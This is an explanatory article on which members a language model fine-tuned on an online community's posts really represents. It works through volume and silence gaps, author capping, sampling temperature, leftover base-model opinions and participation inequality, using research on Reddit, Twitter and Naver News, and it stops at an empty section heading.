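# Whose values does a model fine-tuned on a community's posts represent?

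## What it means for a model to represent a community

A community-tuned model is a language model trained further on the posts, comments or votes of one online community, usually in the hope that it will answer as the community would. Researchers have built such models of political camps and diet forums, and have proposed them as a cheaper, faster substitute for surveys. But most members of an online community write little or nothing, while a few write a great deal, so a model trained on the writing may reflect the ordinary member, the people who post most, or neither.

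In *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT*, for example, He, Chu and colleagues (2024) built models of five political subreddits, which are communities on the discussion site Reddit. The training material includes a question about how the government should tax legalized marijuana, with a different answer for each community. The r/Conservative answer is to avoid high taxes because they strengthen black markets, while the r/Liberal answer is to use the taxes to fund public services and health initiatives. When asked the same question, each finished model should give an answer similar to the one in its training material.

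Nobody in r/Conservative gave the reply, so it is not necessarily what the community thinks. He and colleagues collected posts and comments from January 2019 to December 2022, left out those that authors or moderators had deleted, and sorted the rest by topic. They then gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, batches of 50 texts from each community, and GPT-4o wrote both the questions and the communities' answers. Because the researchers treated every comment as a separate document, a person who wrote twenty comments on marijuana contributed twenty documents, and members who only read contributed none. GPT-4o also wrote the test questions and their answers, which He and colleagues call "semi-ground truths". Human annotators checked these answers, but they were not based on a survey of members. The researchers acknowledge that such a model may not represent members with minority views.

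### What the training does

A language model calculates how probable each possible next word is, given the words so far. In pre-training, developers run an enormous body of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the result a "base model". Researchers who study communities often start from a model that has already had some training as an assistant, as He and colleagues did, so "base model" here means the model before any training on the community's material.

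Fine-tuning a model on a community's posts continues its training on that smaller body of text, which makes it more likely to produce similar text. Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022), in *COMMUNITYLM*, fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, one on about 4.76 million tweets from Republican users and the other on as many from Democratic users. They then gave both copies the opening words "Dr. Fauci is a", referring to the US infectious-disease official who became a partisan figure during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Democratic model's most probable next word was "hero", at 10.4%. The Republican model's was "liar", at 3.0%, followed by "joke" and then "hero", at 2.1%. The difference came from the tweets, which included only users who had posted at least ten original ones, so silent members were missing. Jiang and colleagues warn that the model is no substitute for deeper engagement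 with a community.

In preference training, a person picks the better of two responses, and the training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, either directly or through a second model that has learned to predict people's scores. On a forum, upvotes and downvotes can replace the choices of hired judges. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), for instance, assembled 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits to test whether models can recognize what each community values. Using votes instead of text changes whose views count, because many people vote but never write anything.

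The training method may also affect how far the model moves. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' positions on topics such as immigration and abortion through fine-tuning and preference training. Fine-tuning largely set the positions, and preference training on standard data barely shifted them afterwards, because the chosen and rejected responses expressed nearly the same values. The positions did move when the researchers built pairs of responses that clearly disagreed. Upvoted and downvoted comments on a political forum probably disagree more than standard pairs of assistant replies, so the weak effect of standard data may not carry over to training on votes.

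### Who the community is

"The community" includes people who leave very different kinds and amounts of data. According to *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024), Reddit users submit posts, comment on other people's posts, and upvote or downvote both, while moderators, who are also users, run each subreddit and enforce its rules with the help of automated filters. Heavy posters write a disproportionate share of the text, while occasional posters each write a little, though there may be many of them.

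Voting produces no text, but it influences which text researchers pick. Wen, Lim and Ma (2026), in *Handle with CARE*, took up to five of the highest-scoring comments under a news post as the community's reaction to the news. Voting is also easier than writing. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, asked 58 active members of political subreddits how likely they were to post a view they held, and how likely they were to upvote somebody else's comment expressing it. On a seven-point scale, the averages were 3.87 for posting and 5.47 for upvoting.

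In the twelve subreddits that Zhao and colleagues studied, moderators removed between 16.0% (r/conspiracy) and 41.5% (r/changemyview) of submissions, with a median of 31.9%. Much of what they removed was probably spam or rule-breaking, but a model trained on the remaining posts still learns from a version of the community that moderators have edited.

Silent members, or lurkers, read regularly but post little or nothing. Zhao and colleagues describe them as the majority in most online communities. A collection of posts holds no direct evidence of what they believe. It can also include posts by people who have since left the forum. A model trained on posts from 2019 to 2022 still represents someone who quit in 2020 but omits everyone who joined in 2023. If members left because they disliked where the forum was heading, their old posts may hold much of its recorded dissent.

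Which of these people make up the community depends partly on the purpose. Predicting tomorrow's comment thread requires considering only the people who write, but a claim like "this community opposes the tax" is ordinarily about the membership, so each current member should count once, whether or not they post.

### What "typical" can mean

Even when it is clear who belongs to a community, there is no single obvious way to summarize its opinion. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces several meanings of "representative" that people shift between: typical of a group, a proportionate miniature of it, inclusive of its various parts, or entitled to stand for it as a delegate does. The distinction between the typical and the miniature is old in statistics. When the statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer proposed representative sampling in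 1895, he wanted an "approximate miniature" of the population that would capture variation and extremes. Earlier social research had tended to describe an average case closely.

Suppose a forum has 100 members and each chooses a tax level for marijuana. Forty want no tax, 15 a low one, 20 a moderate one, 15 a high one and 10 a very high one. If the members are ranked by the tax they want, those in the middle want a low one. A model that always replies "low" therefore matches the median view, though only 15 members hold it. A model that always replies "none" matches the mode, or most common view, but anyone relying on it would badly misjudge a vote on whether to tax marijuana at all, because 60 members want some tax. To match the whole distribution, a model would have to give each of the five replies about as often as the members do.

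Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, found that an OpenAI model trained on human feedback matched the most common answers of US Democrats well but did not reproduce the disagreement among them. Its answers implied 99% approval of Joe Biden.

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by matching the overall spread of a community's preferences but missing its favourite. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026), which tests several kinds of match separately, gave 17 models descriptions of Reddit communities and asked how each community's preferences would divide over a set of comments, usually about four. DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the overall spread, but its predicted favourite was the actual favourite only 9.6% of the time, well below what guessing would achieve. When asked just to name the favourite, it was right 31.5% of the time. This is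 probably partly because preferences in the benchmark are often fairly even, so a model can get near the spread by predicting similar shares for every comment, even if it ranks them badly. The benchmark also estimates the actual preferences from upvotes, so they are the preferences of people who vote.

For each question, He and colleagues drew twenty replies from a model, kept the majority reply, and checked it against a single correct answer. A model could score perfectly on this test without representing the community's minorities at all.

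### Values and voice

Fine-tuning on a community's posts teaches a model their vocabulary, tone and choice of subject as well as their opinions. Bhatia and colleagues offer a workable way to isolate the opinions. They define a response's stance as the position it takes on a value-laden question (support, neutral or oppose), and a model's value on a topic as its average stance probabilities over many such questions. "Should we stop immigration?" is a value-laden question, whereas "What is the current immigration rate?" is a factual one that doesn't elicit a stance.

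How people write depends partly on the forum they are writing in. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), a review of research on the site, describes work by Tan and Lee showing that the same users change their vocabulary from one subreddit to another, but nothing suggests that they change their convictions each time. A model can therefore sound exactly like a forum just by using its jargon, and some evaluations reward this. In *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, Chu, He and colleagues (2024) judged models of dieting communities largely on authenticity, emotional tone, toxicity and harm, although they also gave the models a psychological questionnaire on eating disorders, which comes closer to measuring beliefs.

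A model can match a community's overall tone without matching its reactions to particular articles. Wen and colleagues prompted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, without fine-tuning it, to write comments on pandemic news as members of 207 subreddits might have written them. When the prompt gave no information about the subreddit, 37% of the model's comments were sarcastic, compared with 22% of the real ones. When the prompt described the community and told the model to reason step by step, the model's figure fell to 22%, almost exactly the human rate. But the share of its comments whose tone matched any of the sampled real reactions to the same article also fell, from 36% to 31%.

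A community's tone can be hard to distinguish from its values. In *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023), researchers fine-tuned models on partisan tweets, which made the models warmer towards their own side and, to a greater degree, more hostile to the other. When the researchers removed sentences praising the ingroup and attacking the outgroup from the training data, both biases fell to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below it. We can't tell from the tweets alone whether the hostility is a sincere attitude of most partisans, the attitude of the few who tweet most, or just how people write on Twitter.

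A post may also express a stance that its writer doesn't hold. Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues (2026), in *Silence and Noise*, surveyed 390 social media users in the United States, who on average reported some pressure to conform when they stated opinions in public; 29% said they amplified their true views. Posts also may not cover every subject the model is asked about. A model fine-tuned on a forum that argues about guns every day and never mentions pensions can learn plenty about guns, but much of what it says about pensions has to come from the base model, even if the answer is in the forum's style.

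### Three candidate answers

If a community-tuned model represents the typical member, its answers should match a survey that counts each member once, including those who never post, even on questions where the most active posters disagree with everyone else. If it represents the most active posters, its answers to those questions should match theirs instead. Questions on which the two groups agree can't show which group the model represents.

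The model represents neither if it departs from both. It might exaggerate the forum's leaning, or keep opinions from the base model that fine-tuning did not change. Results from He and colleagues give some reason to take the second possibility seriously. On their political questions, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 agreed with the reference answers 60.2% of the time. The same model without fine-tuning, told only the subreddit's name, agreed 61.6% of the time. Agreement with a community's supposed views is thus weak evidence that a model learned them from the community.

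Figures from r/politics, a very large subreddit for US political news, illustrate how a model's answers could indicate whether it represents a community's members or its posts. Zhao and colleagues found that 74.4% of the content shared there leaned liberal, while 58.6% of the active members they surveyed described themselves as liberal. Suppose a model fine-tuned on r/politics answers many questions that divide liberals from others. Liberal answers about 59% of the time would suggest that it represents the members, about 74% would suggest the posts, and 95% would suggest neither. A test that recorded only the most common answer could not distinguish these cases, because that answer would be liberal in all three. The figures are rough guides, because Zhao and colleagues classified links by the leaning of the news outlet, which may differ from that of the person who posted the link, and a survey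 of active members provides little information about silent ones.

No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Activity records show who wrote how much, often for every post on a site, but contain no opinions from people who stayed quiet. Researchers can survey those people about their private beliefs, but the samples are small and depend on who agrees to answer. A field experiment can also show what changes when researchers alter the conditions for taking part. The most direct test of the model itself is to compare a community-tuned model with a survey of the same group, provided that the survey includes silent members. Models trained on votes also reflect people who judge without writing, but not people who do neither. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) uses a model to simulate survey respondents, which it calls "silicon samples". Researchers can check these against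 large opinion polls for what the paper calls algorithmic fidelity, roughly how well a model reproduces a group's pattern of attitudes. The groups in those polls are mostly demographic, such as voters of a given age and party, and seldom the readers of one forum.

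## What the training calculation gives weight to

If fine-tuning worked perfectly, a community-tuned model would reproduce the community's posts and weight each author in proportion to how much they wrote. This prediction follows from the quantity that training minimizes and can be compared with the evidence. The derivation also shows where a real model is likely to depart from the prediction.

### From pooled posts to a mixture of authors

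Suppose a researcher pools N posts, of which author i wrote nᵢ. For every word in every post, the model gives a probability to the word that actually came next. The loss on that word is minus the logarithm of the probability, so it is close to zero if the model gave the word a high probability and large if it gave it a low one. Adding up the losses on all the words of a post x gives −log p(x), where p(x) is the model's probability of producing the whole post. Training tries to minimize the average:

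L = −(1/N) Σ log p(x), summed over all N posts.

Dividing by the number of words instead of the number of posts changes L by a constant factor, so the same model minimizes it. Now group the sum by author. Author i supplies nᵢ of the N terms, so if Lᵢ is the average loss on that author's posts, then

L = Σ wᵢLᵢ, where wᵢ = nᵢ/N.

The researcher never chose these shares. They come from counting every post once.

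It remains to find the p that makes L smallest. Let pᵢ(x) be the probability that a post by author i reads x. Across the whole pool, a post then reads x with probability q(x) = Σ wᵢpᵢ(x). With plenty of posts, L is the cross-entropy between q and p, which equals a constant that depends only on q, plus a measure of how far p is from q. That measure is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are identical. The best possible model is therefore

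p(x) = Σ wᵢpᵢ(x).

Sampling from this model is like picking an author at random and then writing as that person would. An author with 500 posts is 25 times as likely to be picked as one with 20. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kandpal, Pillutla et al., 2023) describes fine-tuning data in the same way, and notes that the training process does not take into account who wrote what. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) derives the special case in which all authors have equal shares and the ideal model is a plain average of them.

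Post length matters less than one might expect. Every post has only one opening word, so if a model could fit the training posts perfectly, writing longer posts would give an author no extra influence over how a new post begins. But a real model can't fit them all perfectly, and long posts supply more of the words it has to fit, so they probably have some extra influence.

The shares also depend on the prompt. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) uses a version of the formula that weights each author by how likely they are to be the one writing in that context. Someone with 5,000 posts about guns and none about pensions has almost no effect on the model's replies about pensions. An author's weight depends on their share of the posts on the question at hand. The prompt's wording can also make a difference, because a prompt full of the regulars' jargon makes it more likely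 that a regular wrote what follows.

### A forum with 1,000 members

Suppose a forum's members disagree about a proposal, and that everyone's posts are equally likely to touch on it.

| Group | Members | Posts each | Share of all posts | Support for the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy posters | 10 | 500 | 73.5% | 80% |
| Occasional posters | 90 | 20 | 26.5% | 50% |
| Silent members | 900 | 0 | 0% | 40% |

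Of the 6,800 posts, 4,900 support the proposal, so the post-weighted average is 72.1%. Counting each of the 100 authors once gives 8 + 45 = 53 supporters, an author-weighted average of 53%. Counting each of the 1,000 members once gives 8 + 45 + 360 = 413 supporters, a member-weighted average of 41.3%.

The post-weighted average is 19.1 points above the author-weighted one. This volume gap exists because some people post more than others. The author-weighted average is 11.7 points above the member-weighted one. This silence gap exists because some people don't post at all. A perfectly trained model would support the proposal in 72% of its replies, although 59% of the forum's members do not support it.

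The example assumes that posts express their authors' views, which they don't always do. The derivation doesn't need this assumption because it is only about text, but inferring opinions from the text does. The example also assumes that supporters and opponents within each group post equally often. If the eight supporters among the heavy posters each wrote more than the two opponents did, the volume gap would be even larger.

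### Counting each author once

Capping every author at 20 posts closes the volume gap. The heavy posters then contribute 200 posts and the occasional posters 1,800, of which 1,060 support the proposal. Those 1,060 posts are 53% of the 2,000 total. The silence gap remains, and because 53% is a majority, the capped model still wrongly favors the proposal.

A cap of 20 posts per author gives every author equal weight here because each wrote at least 20. On a real forum, where many people post once or twice, those people would still count for less than the authors at the cap. The cap also discards 4,800 of the 6,800 posts. An alternative is to keep all the posts and divide the loss on each one by the number its author wrote, which gives every author the same share. But a person's only post then counts as much as another person's 500 combined, so the model may learn incidental details of that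 one post.

Most work on limiting authors' influence comes from research on user-level differential privacy, which guarantees that the finished model would be nearly the same if any one person's text had been missing. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to the field, describes two approaches. The first caps the number of examples from each user before training. The guide suggests the median number per user as a cap, which would be 20 in the forum above. The second samples users instead of posts during training and limits how far each user's data can move the model. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) applies the second approach to language models, averaging each sampled user's effect on the model before combining users. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) gives an algorithm for capping users' examples in very large datasets, including records that belong to several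 users at once, as a comment thread might.

Experiments by Kandpal and colleagues suggest that these limits do reduce an author's influence. They tested whether an attacker could tell if a given user's text was in the fine-tuning data. They treated each website in a set of news articles as a user and added artificial users whose documents all shared a short phrase. With 100 documents per artificial user, the attack scored 77% on a scale where 50% is guessing. With five documents, it did little better than guessing. But they warn that such limits suit only applications with plenty of data and many users, and *How to DP-fy Your Data* adds that the users with the most data may also have the best data.

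Some recent work on social media limits how much prolific authors contribute, for reasons closer to representation. *POLAR* (Bento, Buzelin and colleagues, 2026), which measures the associations in individual users' language, balances training batches across users and offers an optional cap "to curb dominance by prolific accounts". *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) samples 3,800 users per language and gives the model between 3 and 29 earlier exchanges from each, which effectively caps each user's contribution. However, some researchers still pool everything. *RedditPersona* (Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues, 2026) trains models on comments from Reddit communities concerned with urban well-being and describes no limit on how many comments a user could contribute.

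### Why more posts do not help

A cap can't do anything for people who wrote nothing. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error that results when a sample leaves people out in a non-random way:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of opinion across the population, and ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and holding the opinion. The standard deviation is larger when people are more evenly divided. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any sample as long as the recorded opinions are accurate.

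On the example forum, 100 of the 1,000 members post, so f is 0.1 and the square root is 3. With 41.3% support, σ is √(0.413 × 0.587), or about 0.49. An error of 0.117 therefore requires a ρ of only about 0.08. That correlation is enough to make a minority look like a majority here, though most people would call it negligible.

The formula does not include the total number of posts. If all 100 authors wrote ten times as much, f, ρ and the silence gap would stay the same. So would the volume gap, because each author's share of the posts would be unchanged. The extra posts would reduce random noise, so the model would settle more precisely on 72.1%, which is the wrong number if the aim is to represent the members.

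Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." In his main example, the 2016 US presidential election, survey data suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between people saying they would vote for Donald Trump and answering the survey. Even with a correlation that small, responses from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, are about as accurate as a random sample of 400. By the same calculation, the average view of the forum's 100 authors, each counted once, is about as accurate as a random sample of 18 members. Meng also gives a version of the formula for unequal weights, which covers the post-weighted average. Weighting by posts raises the square root in the formula from 3 to about 7.3, so the average over the 6,800 posts is about as accurate as a random sample of two or three members.

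Hearing from new people reduces the error. If half of the forum's members posted and ρ were still 0.08, the error in the author-weighted average would fall to about 4 points. It becomes negligible only when nearly everyone takes part. A 2021 post on a statistics blog, *unrepresentative big surveys*, cautions against assuming that a merely big sample behaves like one that covers 99% of the population.

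The usual remedy in survey research is to give more weight to people who resemble those who are missing. On the forum, the researcher might let the 90 occasional posters stand in for the 900 silent members. The estimate would then be 50.3%, which is better than 53% but still 9 points too high, because silent members' views differ from those of occasional posters. The researcher couldn't detect this error from the posts. Anyone with usernames and a way of classifying posts can calculate the volume gap, but the silence gap depends on ρ, which Meng shows can't be determined from the sample itself, since everyone in it took part.

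### Opinions left over from the base model

So far we have assumed an ideal model, with unlimited data and enough flexibility to fit the mixture exactly. A real model starts with the base model's opinions and moves only part of the way toward those in the posts. If the base model supports the proposal in 30% of its replies and fine-tuning moves it 60% of the distance to the posts, it ends up at 55%. This is close to the author-weighted average only by coincidence, because training did not count authors equally.

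How far the model moves depends partly on the fine-tuning method. Many researchers use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a correction of rank 16 has about 131,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) found that in standard settings LoRA learned substantially less than full fine-tuning but kept more of the base model's performance on other tasks. The tests covered programming and mathematics, so the result may not carry over to opinions. But the review *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) also reports that LoRA changes a model's word probabilities less than full fine-tuning does. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA usually forgets less even when both methods fit the new data equally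 well.

Ghaffari and colleagues trained lightly, using rank 16 and going through the data once. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, fell by 16–34% compared with the base model. The models clearly learned something about how these communities write, but the fall in perplexity can't show how much of that was opinion. At the other extreme, Jiang and colleagues trained all of GPT-2's weights and went through their partisan tweets ten times. When the two models completed phrases such as "Joe Biden is the", 65% of the Republican model's outputs and 70% of the Democratic model's were already in the training tweets, so these outputs can reflect little of the base model.

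Larger models may keep more of their pre-trained behaviour after fine-tuning. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) found that models tend to return to that behaviour, and that this tendency grows with the size of the model and the amount of pre-training data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes this to the pre-training corpus being vastly larger than the fine-tuning set. A forum's posts are also a small set by comparison, although both papers study alignment training rather than fine-tuning on a community's posts.

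The views left over from earlier training also depend on which version of a model the researcher starts from. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) placed three model families on a scale built from a large US election survey. The versions that had only been pre-trained were near the political centre, while those trained further as assistants scored about −2.75 on the 2022 scale, close to the average of −3.06 for strong Democrats. If fine-tuning on the same conservative forum posts stopped halfway, a pre-trained version and an assistant version would therefore probably give different answers.

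An assistant's neutral tone can also hide partisanship learned in pre-training. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) describes an experiment that pushed the internal activity of a model's pre-trained and assistant versions in a partisan direction. The pre-trained version wrote partisan text, while the assistant version kept writing balanced text, even though an internal measure of partisanship moved by the same amount in both. If training on forum posts weakens the assistant's habit of neutrality, some of the partisanship that appears may come from pre-training and not from the forum.

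Fine-tuning can also change a model's opinions on questions where the posts express none. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning often shifted models' scores on a political questionnaire significantly, but that the shifts did not depend on the content of the training data. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), researchers trained models to favour sports teams from either the coastal or the southern United States, expecting the models' politics to shift to match the region. Instead, both sets of models changed in similar ways, becoming more supportive of both gun rights and abortion than the base model. The researchers suspect that the models had mainly learned to state opinions, because the base model usually denied having any.

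*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on economic material with either a left-wing or a right-wing slant, and did find a shift in a consistent direction. Asked an open question about Black people, the right-wing model attributed the remaining disparities mainly to skills and preferences instead of discrimination, though its training material covered only economics. The results probably differ because economic views go together with other political views in the pre-training text far more reliably than sports loyalties do. A model fine-tuned on a low-tax forum might therefore acquire a full set of conservative opinions, including some that the forum's members reject.

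### How temperature exaggerates the majority

Even a model that has learned the mixture exactly may not reproduce it in its replies. Developers usually set a temperature, τ, which controls how strongly the model favours its most probable words. The model raises each word's probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 doesn't change the probabilities, while lower temperatures make the most probable word more likely and the rest less likely overall.

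Suppose the reply is a single word, either "support" or "oppose", with probabilities of 72.1% and 27.9%. At a temperature of 0.7, which Ghaffari and colleagues used, the probability of "support" rises to 79%. At 0.5 it is 87%, and at 0.2 it is 99%. In longer replies, the temperature affects each word in turn, so its effect on the final position is harder to calculate, but lower temperatures generally favour whatever is most common.

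Zhang and colleagues show that sampling at a low temperature amounts to a majority vote among the people who produced the data. They trained models on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000 or 1,300, and at a temperature close to zero the models played at a rating of about 1,500. Different players make different mistakes, so the vote removes many of them. Abreu and colleagues found the same effect when they fine-tuned GPT-2 on text from 100 simulated writers, each of whom got only a fifth of the facts right. The model was right more than 80% of the time when it always gave its most probable answer, but at a temperature of 1 it was about as accurate as a single writer.

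This is an advantage in chess, but on a forum the minority's views are not mistakes. The vote is also counted by post, not by member, so the ten heavy posters would win it. Even a model that had learned the true member-weighted average of 41.3% would support the proposal in only 15% of its replies at a temperature of 0.2. Taking the majority of twenty replies, as He and colleagues did, has a similar effect even at a temperature of 1, because a position taken in 72% of replies wins nearly every time. Jiang and colleagues avoided this by drawing 1,000 replies to each prompt at a temperature of 1 and averaging their sentiment.

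### Who is in the training file

The shares in the formula are shares of the training file, which may differ a good deal from shares of the forum. Researchers often drop people who post rarely, because they leave too little text to learn from. Ghaffari and colleagues kept users with at least ten comments across at least two subreddits when constructing their communities. *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities* (2026), which models discussions on r/science, kept comments only from authors with at least eight earlier ones. Kandpal and colleagues set the minimum at 100 for their Reddit data. Such filters increase the weight of frequent posters, which a cap would reduce. On the example forum, a minimum of 50 posts would remove all 90 occasional posters and leave a model whose output supports the proposal 80% of the time.

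Other filters work less directly. Jiang and colleagues dropped tweets of fewer than ten tokens (words or pieces of words), which removed a larger share of the tweets by people who write tersely. Ghaffari and colleagues collected posts partly from Reddit's "hot" and "top" lists, so other users' votes affected which discussions were included.

Repeated text gives its author more weight. If one of the forum's heavy posters pasted the same supportive message another 1,000 times, the post-weighted average would rise from 72.1% to 75.6%. Such repetition is common enough to matter. In the news data that Kandpal and colleagues used, 11% of articles were exact duplicates of others from the same website. Removing one author's duplicates is therefore sensible, but removing duplicates across authors is riskier. If 50 people each write "I agree" and the software keeps one copy, 49 people lose a post that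 expressed their view.

Finally, some of the accounts may be automated. Five bots that each wrote 500 supportive posts would raise the forum's post-weighted average to 79.6%. With a cap of 20 posts per account, the average would be 55.2%, about two points above the figure without the bots, but whoever runs them could get round the cap by opening more accounts. Bots are hard to identify from individual posts, since *When Detection Fails* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models can write social media posts that detectors miss. Looking at everything an account has written may work better. Bento and colleagues cleanly separated 1,140 AI-run Twitter accounts from as many human ones by their patterns of word use, though a bot fine-tuned on the forum's own posts would presumably be harder to spot.

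## Who writes the posts: records of online activity

The size of the volume gap depends on how unevenly a community's authors post and whether the most active ones think differently from the rest. Activity records show this unevenness in great detail, and some researchers have also used them to estimate users' tone or political position.

### The 90-9-1 rule

The best-known description of this unevenness is a rule of thumb from Jakob Nielsen, a web-usability consultant. In *The 90-9-1 Rule for Participation Inequality* (2006), he wrote that in most online communities 90% of users only read, 9% contribute occasionally, and 1% make most of the contributions. He credited Will Hill, a former colleague at Bell Communications Research, with first studying the pattern in depth in the early 1990s. The example forum in the previous section follows the rule exactly, with 900 silent members, 90 occasional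 posters and 10 heavy ones.

Nielsen wrote only that participation "more or less follows" the rule, and Kim and Noh (2026), in *Disproportionate Voices*, point out that the rule lacks rigorous testing. Measurements from actual sites fit some parts of it better than others. Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper (2015), in *Wisdom of the Crowd or Wisdom of a Few?*, analysed almost every tweet from March to May 2009. Of 42 million accounts, 71% posted nothing, well short of the rule's 90%. But the rule was about right for the most active users, since 0.7% of the accounts wrote half of the tweets. In a second dataset, of Facebook users in New Orleans, at least 37% never posted on anyone's wall. Neither figure counts silent members exactly, because an account that posts nothing may belong to a regular reader or to someone who has stopped using the site.

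### How concentrated posting is

Kim and Noh studied a much longer record from Naver News, a South Korean site that gathers articles from many outlets and lets readers comment on them. They collected 260 million comments that 6.2 million users posted between January 2008 and September 2020 on the 30 most-read articles each day in each of six sections. On average, the top 10% of commenters wrote 50.11% of the comments, and the least active wrote 14.99%. The second figure is the share of the bottom half of commenters in a preprint of the study (Kim and Noh, 2025), but of the bottom 40% in the published version.

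They summarized the inequality with two indexes that economists use for incomes. The Gini index is the average difference between two randomly chosen users' comment counts, divided by twice the average count. It is 0 if everyone comments equally often and close to 1 if one person writes nearly everything. The Palma index is the top 10%'s share of the comments divided by the bottom 40%'s share. Two sites can have the same Gini index even if one has a few extreme posters and the other has many people who barely post, so it is useful to also compare the most and least active users with the Palma index.

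Among the example forum's 100 authors, the Gini index is 0.64 and the Palma index is 6.25. Adding the 900 silent members raises the Gini index to 0.96 and makes the Palma index impossible to calculate, because the bottom 40% wrote nothing. Kim and Noh counted only people who commented, so their figures understate the inequality among all of Naver's readers.

By both measures, politics was the most unequal section, while science and culture were among the least. Comments were also more concentrated on the most widely read stories, although these might be expected to draw more occasional commenters. In the preprint, both indexes generally rose in the weeks before South Korea's presidential elections of 2012 and 2017 and the impeachment of President Park Geun-hye in 2016. But the Gini index did not rise further before the 2017 election, apparently because it had stayed high since the impeachment.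 A training file collected during an election season may therefore give frequent commenters more weight than one from a quiet year.

The share of users who write half of the posts also depends on the length of the period measured. Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper found that 5.8% of active Twitter users wrote half of the tweets in a single week, but only 2.4% wrote half over three months. The number of these heavy users grew from about 232,000 to 294,000, while the number of accounts that had tweeted at least once tripled because occasional users kept appearing.

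Naver seems to follow the same pattern. The 50.11% figure comes from ranking users afresh each month. To analyse tone, Kim and Noh also sampled 1% of the comments from each of several groups of users, apparently ranked over the whole 13 years. The sample from the top 1% of users contained 1.34 million comments. One percent of all comments is 2.6 million, so the top 1% of users wrote about half of all comments. Researchers who build community-tuned models often pool several years of posts, as He and colleagues did, so the long-run share probably better reflects the data such models learn from.

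### When concentration changes the average

Concentration alone does not create a volume gap. If heavy posters held the same mix of views as everyone else, a model could learn mostly from them and still match the average author. For any group of authors,

volume gap = r × (s/m) × σ.

Here m is the average number of posts per author, s is the standard deviation of that number, σ is the standard deviation of opinion, and r is the correlation across authors between number of posts and opinion. The formula follows from the definitions of the two averages. On the example forum, s/m is 144/68, or about 2.1, σ is about 0.5, and r is 0.18, which gives the 19-point gap. The 90-9-1 rule and the Gini index describe how unequally people post but give no information about r.

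People can easily confuse how much a group posts with how many people are in it. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, reanalysed data on Reddit comments that other researchers had gathered over 18 months. They counted a comment as severely toxic if a Google classifier predicted that nine in ten people would see it that way. Only 3.1% of active accounts had posted at least one such comment, but those accounts wrote 33.3% of all the content on the site, toxic or not. Americans in three surveys guessed, on average, that about 41% of accounts had posted one.

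An account that posts more has more chances to post a toxic comment, so the accounts that have posted at least one could write a third of Reddit's comments without belonging to unusually hostile people. Suppose that 95% of accounts write 10 comments each, 5% write 600 each, and every comment has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of being severely toxic, whoever writes it. About 1% of the light accounts and 45% of the heavy ones will then post at least one severely toxic comment. The accounts that do will make up 3.2% of all accounts and write 34.5% of the comments, almost exactly the same shares as in the Reddit data.

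The real accounts fit this explanation fairly well. The 3.1% of accounts with at least one toxic comment wrote about 580 comments each, compared with roughly 37 for the others. When Lee and colleagues lowered the classifier's threshold from 0.9 to 0.5, that share rose to 33.1%. The two headline percentages cannot show whether heavy posters on Reddit are as civil as light ones, because they do not include the share of each group's comments that were toxic.

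Kim and Noh did calculate that share for Naver. They trained a classifier to label comments as civil, uncivil (profanity and personal attacks) or hateful (attacks on groups such as women, foreigners or religious people).

| Commenters | Civil | Uncivil | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 40% | 61.0% | 33.2% | 5.8% |
| Top 10%, without the top 1% | 44.2% | 44.2% | 11.6% |
| Top 1% | 40.0% | 44.8% | 15.2% |

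Frequent commenters were thus more hostile per comment, and the result held with four other classifiers. The differences were largest in politics. These figures also give a rough estimate of the volume gap in tone. Of all the comments that Kim and Noh sampled from the three groups, 58% are uncivil or hateful, but the figure falls to about 42% if each user counts equally. A model that learned the pooled comments perfectly would therefore be hostile more than half the time, although users' comments are mostly civil when averaged by user. The estimate leaves out the middle half of commenters, whose tone the study did not report.

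Hostility is only a partial guide to opinion, since people on either side of an argument about a tax may write rude comments. The correlation also doesn't show why the groups differ. Within a section, a doubling of the Palma index was associated with a rise of about 3.9 percentage points in hostility, but Kim and Noh caution that they cannot tell whether concentration causes the rise. Nearly all of the month-to-month change came from the groups themselves becoming more or less hostile, rather than from changes in how much each group wrote.

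### A subreddit with few regulars

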